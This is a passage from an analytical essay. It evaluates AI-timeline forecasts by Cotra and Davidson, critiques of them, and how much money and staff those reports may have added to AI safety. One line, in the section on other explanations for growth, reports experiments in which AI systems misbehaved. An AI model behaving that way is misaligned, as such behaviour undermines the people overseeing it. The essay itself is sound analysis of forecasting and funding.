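Crox estimated that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that automating all tasks would take six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them. Extrapolating from the 2024 models therefore puts full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below the original 10³⁶. With both changes, the model gives late 2028, and Crox's average over several scenarios is 2030. He calls the second change more debatable than the first, and thinks the 2.5% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.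 If Davidson had known the true growth rates in 2023, his report would have given a date in the mid-2030s, earlier than 2043 but later than 2030.

Crox's updated model may also put AI's effect on progress too late. In his central scenario, AI barely speeds up overall progress before 2028. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the feedback Davidson described began earlier and was stronger than Crox's model predicted.

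Some reviewers had expected Davidson's forecast to prove too early. Trent Kannegieter argued that AI was still a major breakthrough or two away from abstract reasoning, so adding compute to existing methods wouldn't be enough. Forecasters who follow the field closely have since moved towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave 2028 as its estimate for when AI would be so useful for coding that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier.

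### Was the method unsound?

Yudkowsky thinks better numbers would not have fixed Cotra's report. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imaginary conversations with forecasters from 1988 onwards, he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at that level of knowledge. In his view, people can graph the first but know very little about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast.

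His best example is Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive then because nobody knew how to build it.

Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra had probably overestimated the computing power needed to build AI. Her estimate was based on the most efficient method known in 2020, but he expected people to find and use more efficient ones over the next 30 years. Cotra's model already assumed that algorithms would improve, but he thought it greatly underestimated how much. If the required computing power halves only every two to three years, then researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the Go program AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers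 were only just learning to train neural networks with several layers.

This part of the critique held up best because it targeted the number that later turned out to be most wrong. Yudkowsky offered no better number, but anyone who took his test seriously would have moved to an earlier date. The blogger Nostalgebraist made nearly the same point when he noted, almost in passing, that little research supported the forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that using single values instead of ranges for the rates of progress made her model overconfident. The model put the probability of a date as early as today's typical median below 10%.

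Alexander disagrees with Yudkowsky that the whole method failed. Yudkowsky expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but in Alexander's view this hadn't happened by February 2026. He thinks more compute had kept producing better models at a fairly predictable rate, and that replacing one or two inputs was enough to give a date that now looks reasonable. In 2024, companies began having models spend more computation on reasoning before they answer, but he considers this change too small to have invalidated the forecast. He also gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AI would come before 2050 either way, because if existing methods were going to take that long, people would look for better ones.

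Yudkowsky was probably right that the date was too late, which matters more for a reader's decisions than whether the method was sound. But he gave people little to plan with. He offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, and *Biological Anchors* notes that the offer wasn't entirely serious. In 2025, Karnofsky defended himself by saying he knew of very few people who had contradicted his probabilities with comparably specific ones that now looked more correct. He credited Kokotajlo as one of them.

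### Who would people have listened to instead?

Yudkowsky's more serious charge is that the report's respectability did harm, which is the point of his sinking-ship comparison. He argues that a wealthy foundation's 30-year median made anyone who said AI might come much sooner look like a crank. He doesn't think the report's 10–15% chance by 2036 excuses this, because a small probability, stated calmly, also leads people to think they don't need to hurry. He believes that only ChatGPT changed the public's mind, and that afterwards the foundation's views were "strongly net negative".

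He accepts that the report's effect depends on whom people would have listened to without Open Philanthropy. It delayed them if they would have listened to him, but probably hurried them along if they would have listened to ordinary experts and forecasters.

The best evidence about ordinary forecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which ran from June to October and included 80 superforecasters. The questions that resemble inputs to Cotra's model each got answers from 31 or 32 of them. They answered about two years after she posted her draft, so they had more evidence than she did.

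| Question | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute required | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters' figure for spending was already too low when they gave it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 in 2022. Epoch later estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost $400 million. Compared with that estimate, Cotra's figure of $1 billion was two and a half times too high and the superforecasters' figure was more than eleven times too low. Hadshar had similarly concluded in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* that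 Cotra was a bit too aggressive and the superforecasters were much too conservative.

The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did, though Epoch estimated at the time that progress was faster than either had forecast, with the compute needed halving every nine months. The comparison is loose because the tournament only asked about image recognition.

Hadshar also put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. This moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow so slowly. Their direct forecasts were even further from Cotra's. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. A policymaker who had relied on well-regarded forecasters instead of Open Philanthropy in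 2022 would have seen little reason to prepare for transformative AI.

Yudkowsky suspects that forecasters could tell what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear and gave it those answers. A participant in the 2025 discussion replied that forecasters trying to please the foundation would have given earlier dates, closer to its own. Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned separate forecasts about AI benchmarks, said that basically everyone had underestimated progress on one set of competition mathematics problems, though the better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise. It seems more likely that most people didn't foresee the progress of the 2020s.

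Even the people most alert to fast progress were often surprised. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. According to the same participant, Yudkowsky had earlier put the probability of this at 16% and Christiano at 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but a reader who trusted either of them would have expected it not to happen.

### Two readers

Whether the report helped or misled someone depends on what they believed before they read it. If a reader in 2021 expected transformative AI in 2100 and moved halfway to the report's median of 2050, they would then expect it in 2075. A reader who originally expected it in 2030 would move to 2040. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, the first reader's error will have fallen from 68 years to 43, and the second reader's will have grown from two years to eight.

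The first reader's forecast has become 25 years more accurate and the second's only six years less accurate, but those figures are misleading because they don't measure how the forecasts change what people do. The first reader, who now expects AI in 2075, may still leave the problem to the next generation, while the second, who moved from 2030 to 2040, may drop a project that could have been ready in time and start a slower one.

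The probability readers give to transformative AI by 2036 is a better guide to how they will act. Suppose one reader thought the chance was 2% and another thought it was 70%, and each averaged their estimate with Cotra's 15%. The first would rise to 8.5%, close to the 10% that Karnofsky considered enough for urgent action. The second would fall to 42.5%, still well above that level. Readers who looked at the early probabilities could therefore have gained a lot from the report or lost fairly little, while those who remembered only "2050" could have lost more.

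In 2020 most people with an opinion on the subject, including many in effective altruism, resembled the first reader. One participant in the 2025 discussion said the report had helped move such people in the right direction. Cotra also noted in the report's footnotes that advisers she respected expected AI sooner. But many people already working on AI risk resembled the second reader. Cotra said in 2022 that she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short, although almost everyone outside her circle would have said the opposite.

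So the report probably made many outsiders' beliefs more accurate and some insiders' beliefs less accurate. There were far fewer insiders, but they were the people doing the work, and a few of them slowing down could have mattered more than a slight change of opinion among thousands of outsiders. There is little sign that they slowed down. Most of those who answered Yudkowsky doubted that the foundation had based its grants on the median, and Kokotajlo used Cotra's own framework to argue for 2030. Nobody in the discussion described putting off a project because of the 2050 date, but that is weak evidence, since people who lost interest in AI safety in 2021 probably weren't reading the thread four years later.

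### Could the reports have sped AI up?

An accurate forecast can also do harm. Someone who becomes convinced that powerful AI is near and will transform the world may decide to build it or invest in a company that does. Yudkowsky was guarding against this in 2021, when he used "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of a model works on each input, as an example of how AI could become cheaper. He added that he would not have mentioned it if he had thought it promising, because "I don't want to make timelines shorter". Developers have since used it in many leading models. They didn't need his help to find it, but the example shows how hard it is to know which ideas are safe to discuss.

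Davidson's takeoff model includes a version of this danger. At a point he calls "wake-up", investors and governments realise that AI could soon produce tens of trillions of dollars a year, and they increase their spending as fast as they can. A report that persuaded them early would bring forward both wake-up and the date in the forecast. When Crox raised the model's yearly growth in chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40%, takeoff became about four months shorter. A single report could hardly raise global spending that much, so its effect on the length of takeoff would be much smaller.

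The record of investment suggests that the companies had other reasons to spend. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, a year before Cotra posted her draft, and Kokotajlo has estimated that about half of it was for computing. GPT-3 then gave investors a demonstration they could try. Spending on AI since 2020 has also been close to what Cotra and Davidson forecast, and it might have been well above that if their reports had brought in a lot of extra money. The reports could still have had a smaller effect on investors, or an effect on researchers instead. A few talented people who joined AI companies because they had read that AI was near could have contributed to the faster progress in algorithms, and spending figures wouldn't show this.

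Companies use the argument to raise money, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it told investors that the leading developers would soon be impossible to catch. The reasoning is close to Davidson's, though Anthropic's founders had been thinking about such things for years and didn't need to borrow it. The prospect of a runaway lead gives investors a reason to buy shares, even though people worried about safety see it as a reason for caution.

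Crox thought this risk had become minor by 2025 because the industry was already so large and so determined to build AGI that warnings from people worried about AI were unlikely to speed it up much. He thought it was more important to help the public and governments prepare. His argument is weaker for 2020 and 2021, when far fewer investors were thinking about AGI and a persuasive report could have made more difference. But most of the reports' readers then were already worried about AI, and the versions that reached a wider public, such as Karnofsky's interview with Klein, came with warnings about the danger.

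Fear of attracting builders was also reportedly why the advisers at the private talk in 2018 kept their short timelines secret. If the recollection is accurate, the public could read Cotra's median of 2050 but had no way of knowing that people close to the foundation took much earlier dates seriously. Secrecy meant to keep builders from hurrying would then have added to the harm Yudkowsky complains about, by making a 30-year forecast look more like the settled view of informed people than it was.

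Another participant in the discussion wished that people in this position would publish "hashes" of their beliefs. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It reveals nothing about the text, but anyone who later sees the original can check that it matches. If the advisers had published a hash in 2018, they could now prove what they had expected, though publishing it would not have warned anyone at the time.

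## How much money and talent did the reports add?

In 2019, when Cotra began her report, AI safety received about $40 million. In 2026, the field's main funders expect to give about $1.8 billion. Both reports came out while funding was growing. If they account for even 1% of the 2026 total, that is about $18 million in one year.

### How much the field spent

Estimates of spending vary widely because people define AI safety differently. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he last updated in January 2025, defines it narrowly as research that aims to reduce the risks of AGI, such as human extinction. He leaves out work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs, and takes his yearly totals mostly from the grant records of the big effective altruist funds. By this measure, giving rose by an average of about $13 million a year.

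McAleese counted $63.6 million of AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024. The foundation's own figure for that year, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $168 million, about 2.6 times as much. The foundation's figure includes security work and "fieldbuilding", which means training and supporting people who might join the field.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for the whole AI safety field, whereas the three funds in McAleese's count gave about $80 million in total.

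The newest figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 list of eleven funders. Many of its numbers are best guesses based on public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All AI safety spending, by the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate |
| 2019 | $40 million | Money from effective altruism, by 80,000 Hours' estimate |
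| 2020 | $10–50 million | Work to reduce AI risk, by Toby Ord's estimate |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, narrow definition |
| 2024 | about $80 million | The same three funds |
| 2025 | about $550 million | The bulletin's funders, broader definition |
| 2026 | about $1.8 billion | The same list, including what funders are expected to give |

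The jump after 2024 comes partly from a change of definition, but much of it is real. Coefficient Giving's own figure doubled to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. By the bulletin's numbers, the foundation's share of the total is falling, from about 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, because other funders' giving is growing faster. The forecasts for those funders are rough. For example, the bulletin's $350 million for Longview Philanthropy is twice what Longview appears to have moved in the first half of the year.

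Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment methods. That is about twice what McAleese counted from all three funds in 2024. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need.

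These totals leave out several large sums. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency, nearly twice the $336 million that McAleese gives for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017. McAleese excluded the donation from his chart, and one reader doubted that the institute could spend that much quickly. McAleese estimated that AI companies spent about $32 million a year (range $19–54 million) on their own safety teams. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023.

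Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology scholar and critic of the field, has spent years mapping what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The group included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Her figure is cumulative, so it can't be compared directly with the yearly totals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

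### How many people worked in it

McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), his estimates were 600 and 500. The 500 figure is based on a broader definition than his funding estimates. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study harms that AI is already causing.

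McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many staff to count. His technical count grew by about 21% a year. Working backwards at that rate gives about 230 technical staff in 2020, but this is probably too high because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. For example, he counted Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 researchers then, whereas McAleese's method gave about 50.

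The recent figures are more likely to be too low. Another reader noticed that McAleese kept raising his older counts as he found people he had missed, and suggested that the current technical count might need to rise by 50–100%, which would bring the whole field to between 1,400 and 1,700 people. McAleese lists only about 110 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which could mean two or three hundred people.

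### A formula for the reports' share

To estimate what the reports added, take each donor or group of recruits, multiply what they brought by the probability that they wouldn't have come without the reports, and add up the results:

*resources added = (resources of group 1 × probability 1) + (resources of group 2 × probability 2) + …*

Some funders might still have given without the reports, but given less. For such a funder, the "probability" is the expected share of its giving that would not have happened without the reports. People whom the reports discouraged would count as negative amounts.

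The cases below use figures for 2025, the last complete year, from the bulletin for money and from McAleese for staff. All the percentages and the division of staff by when they joined are assumptions. The low case assumes that the reports changed almost nobody's decision, and the high case is generous about the reports' influence.

| Group | Size in 2025 | Low case | High case | Added, low | Added, high |
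|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 0% | 5% | $0 | $20 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund and Long-Term Future Fund | $38 million | 0% | 2% | $0 | $0.8 million |
| All other funders | $116 million | 1% | 15% | $1.2 million | $17.4 million |
| **All money** | **$554 million** | | | **$1.2 million** | **$38 million** |
| Staff who joined before Cotra's draft | 250 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
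| Staff who joined between the draft and the end of 2022 | 150 | 2% | 15% | 3 | 23 |
| Staff who joined later | 700 | 0.5% | 3% | 4 | 21 |
| **All staff** | **1,100** | | | **7** | **44** |

The 5% for Coefficient Giving would be right if there were a one-in-four chance that it would have given a fifth less to AI safety without the reports. Karnofsky's account of his own thinking suggests a lower figure, since he was already acting on early dates for advanced AI. The 15% for other funders is also generous, because no major donor has publicly named either report as the reason for giving. The percentage is lower for people who joined after 2022 than for earlier recruits, because nearly all the later group had seen ChatGPT.

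The reports therefore account for between 0.2% and 7% of the field's money. More than half of that range comes from the assumption about Coefficient Giving. Raising the share of its budget attributed to the reports from 0% to 5% adds $20 million, while raising the share for all other funders from 1% to 15% adds $16 million. Each percentage point of Coefficient Giving's budget is $4 million, but there is little evidence that the reports affected that budget at all.

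For staff, the two groups of recruits contribute about equally to the gap. If McAleese missed as many people as his reader suspected, the high case would rise from 44 to between 55 and 67. The choice of percentages matters much more, because it changes the estimate by a factor of more than six.

Applying the high percentages to the giving expected in 2026 would produce about $165 million, but those percentages would be much harder to defend. Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency to rapid progress in AI, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and its grantmaking leader's daily use of AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total, gets its wealth from an AI company.

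### Money that came early

Some donors who would have given anyway may have given sooner because of the reports. Counting their gifts as added money would exaggerate the effect, because a gift made in 2023 instead of 2025 doesn't increase the total by the end of 2025. Suppose money is worth 10% more for each year it arrives sooner. In the high case, if a fifth of the $116 million from other funders (about $23 million) came two years early, the benefit equals about $4.6 million of extra giving. In a low case, if 2% came one year early, the benefit is about $230,000.

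The premium for early money could be higher than 10%. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received now is worth more than money received in two years. This conclusion gives the foundation a reason to encourage other donors to hurry, but the argument is sound for a field with a deadline.

Recruits differ from donors because someone who starts in 2021 instead of 2023 does two more years of work before transformative AI arrives. If a tenth of the 700 later recruits started one year sooner because of the reports, the field gained 70 person-years of work, more than the 44 extra people in the high case contributed during 2025.

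### Other explanations for the growth

Several other things could have produced most of the same growth:

- Earlier books and essays by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had been persuading people for years, and estimated spending had already risen from $9 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019.
- GPT-3 and ChatGPT let people see progress in AI without reading a forecast.
- FTX's Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million in the first eight months of 2022 and, as Fortune (2022) reported, promised to give up to $1 billion a year in future, much of it to similar work, before it collapsed that November.
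- Personal networks may have recruited more people than any publication, as the answers to Rose's survey suggest.
- AI has made some potential donors very rich, and Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, expected the boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy.

The timing can't show which of these causes was responsible, because most of them occurred close together. McAleese's count of technical staff starts rising quickly around 2020, which fits Cotra's draft, GPT-3 and the growth of effective altruism equally well. His count of non-technical staff starts rising faster around 2023, soon after both ChatGPT and Davidson's post. There are also only a few yearly totals to compare with so many possible causes.

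Delays make the dates even less useful. A student who read Karnofsky's summary in 2021 might take a safety job in 2024, so some of the growth that seems to result from ChatGPT could have earlier causes. The causes also reinforced one another. ChatGPT may have persuaded someone who had ignored Cotra's report for two years to take it seriously, in which case neither ChatGPT nor the report would have been enough alone.

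Much of the recent growth in Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants probably comes from a general decision to spend faster, because its grants for other causes are growing too. Its grants for biosecurity, which includes preventing pandemics, grew at least fivefold, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by September 2026. It expects a sixfold increase for AI safety over the same period. It is also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison because the foundation worries that AI will make biological weapons easier to build. Concern for farm animals, however, doesn't depend on when AI will arrive.

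In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the foundation's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, list what had changed since they entered the field in 2015: faster progress, wider agreement about the dangers, experiments in which AI systems misbehaved, and competition between governments. They value research on timelines and takeoff speeds, but don't mention it as a reason for the field's growth. However, they were explaining a strategy to outsiders and had no particular reason to trace where each supporter came from.

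A better test would compare similar people who did and didn't encounter the reports. For example, introductory courses changed their reading lists over the years, so a course organiser could check whether participants were more likely to become AI safety researchers if their group read Karnofsky's summary.

### Did new donors add money or replace it?

Suppose a donor persuaded by Cotra's report gives $1 million to a research group that Open Philanthropy was about to fund. If the foundation has a fixed budget for AI safety, it will spend the freed $1 million on its next-best AI safety grant, and the field gains the full amount. If it instead funds every grant that meets some standard of quality, it may spend the freed money on another cause or keep it. Coefficient Giving now intends to keep expanding as long as it finds opportunities worth funding. That resembles the second approach, so some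 outside money would replace its own.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged this problem in its review of 2024. It promised to be upfront with donors about the risk that their gifts would free up money for other uses, but had no clear principles for dealing with that risk. Funders overlapped considerably. Both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the technical research groups Redwood Research and FAR AI. Open Philanthropy also provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022.

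This substitution happened in reverse after FTX collapsed, when Open Philanthropy's emergency round funded some of the Future Fund's grantees. If the Future Fund had survived, Open Philanthropy could have kept that money or spent it elsewhere.

In other cases outside donors could pay for work that Good Ventures wouldn't or couldn't support. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give most of Coefficient Giving's money, is a poor fit for some conservative policy groups. 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* gives more examples: political campaigns, which foundations can't legally fund, and more than 20 think tanks outside the United States, many of which don't want to seem influenced by an American organisation. It also suggests that Open Philanthropy was underfunding technical non-profits because it had trouble hiring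 grantmakers. Nearly all the money a new donor gave to any of these would have been additional.

Many of Open Philanthropy's best grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from a new donor could let them accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. In the high case, the $17 million from other funders could have raised total spending by anywhere from nothing, if it all replaced Good Ventures' money, to about $35 million, if Good Ventures matched all of it.

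In 2025 the foundation gave an even higher estimate, reporting that the grants it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants Good Ventures was willing to make. At that rate the $17 million would do as much good as $35–87 million from Good Ventures, well above the $20 million attributed to the foundation in the high case. The foundation's estimate comes from an appeal for donors, so it may be optimistic. It also describes 2025, when the foundation had a clear idea of the gaps it couldn't fill, whereas in 2021 there were fewer policy groups for outside donors to support.

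### Was money or talent scarcer?

When the reports first circulated, the field lacked capable people more than it lacked money. This fits with Cotra's view in early 2021 that she would have wanted to save most of an extra $10 billion. FTX then became a second large source of funding, and 80,000 Hours argued that money could be raised quickly while researchers took years to train. During those two years, a recruit was probably worth more to the field than a donor who could pay one researcher's salary.

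Experienced people were in shortest supply. In the summer of 2023 MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, had 460 applicants and accepted about 60. The programme cost less than $1 million to run, so McAleese doubted that money was the main limit. He thought the field had few people who could supervise others or start such a programme themselves. He also thought that money could create talent by paying for training, and that talent could attract money because donors give more when they see good projects.

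After FTX's collapse, money became scarcer for many organisations, and by 2025 Open Philanthropy was calling the field profoundly underfunded. That year Berger and Oehlsen also described a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck". Experienced staff remained scarce as the field grew. At the end of 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations could not take on promising juniors because they lacked senior researchers. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said that staff time was the main limit on its work. About 70 of its staff were working on AI safety, according to the bulletin, so each would have to oversee roughly $14 million of grants that year.

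These shortages make early recruits especially valuable. Someone who joined the field in 2021 because of Karnofsky's summary would have had about four years of experience when MATS held its interviews. In such a young field, that is enough to begin supervising others. The high case has only 23 recruits from that period, but if each had trained two or three newcomers, they would have added more people to the field than the reports brought in directly.
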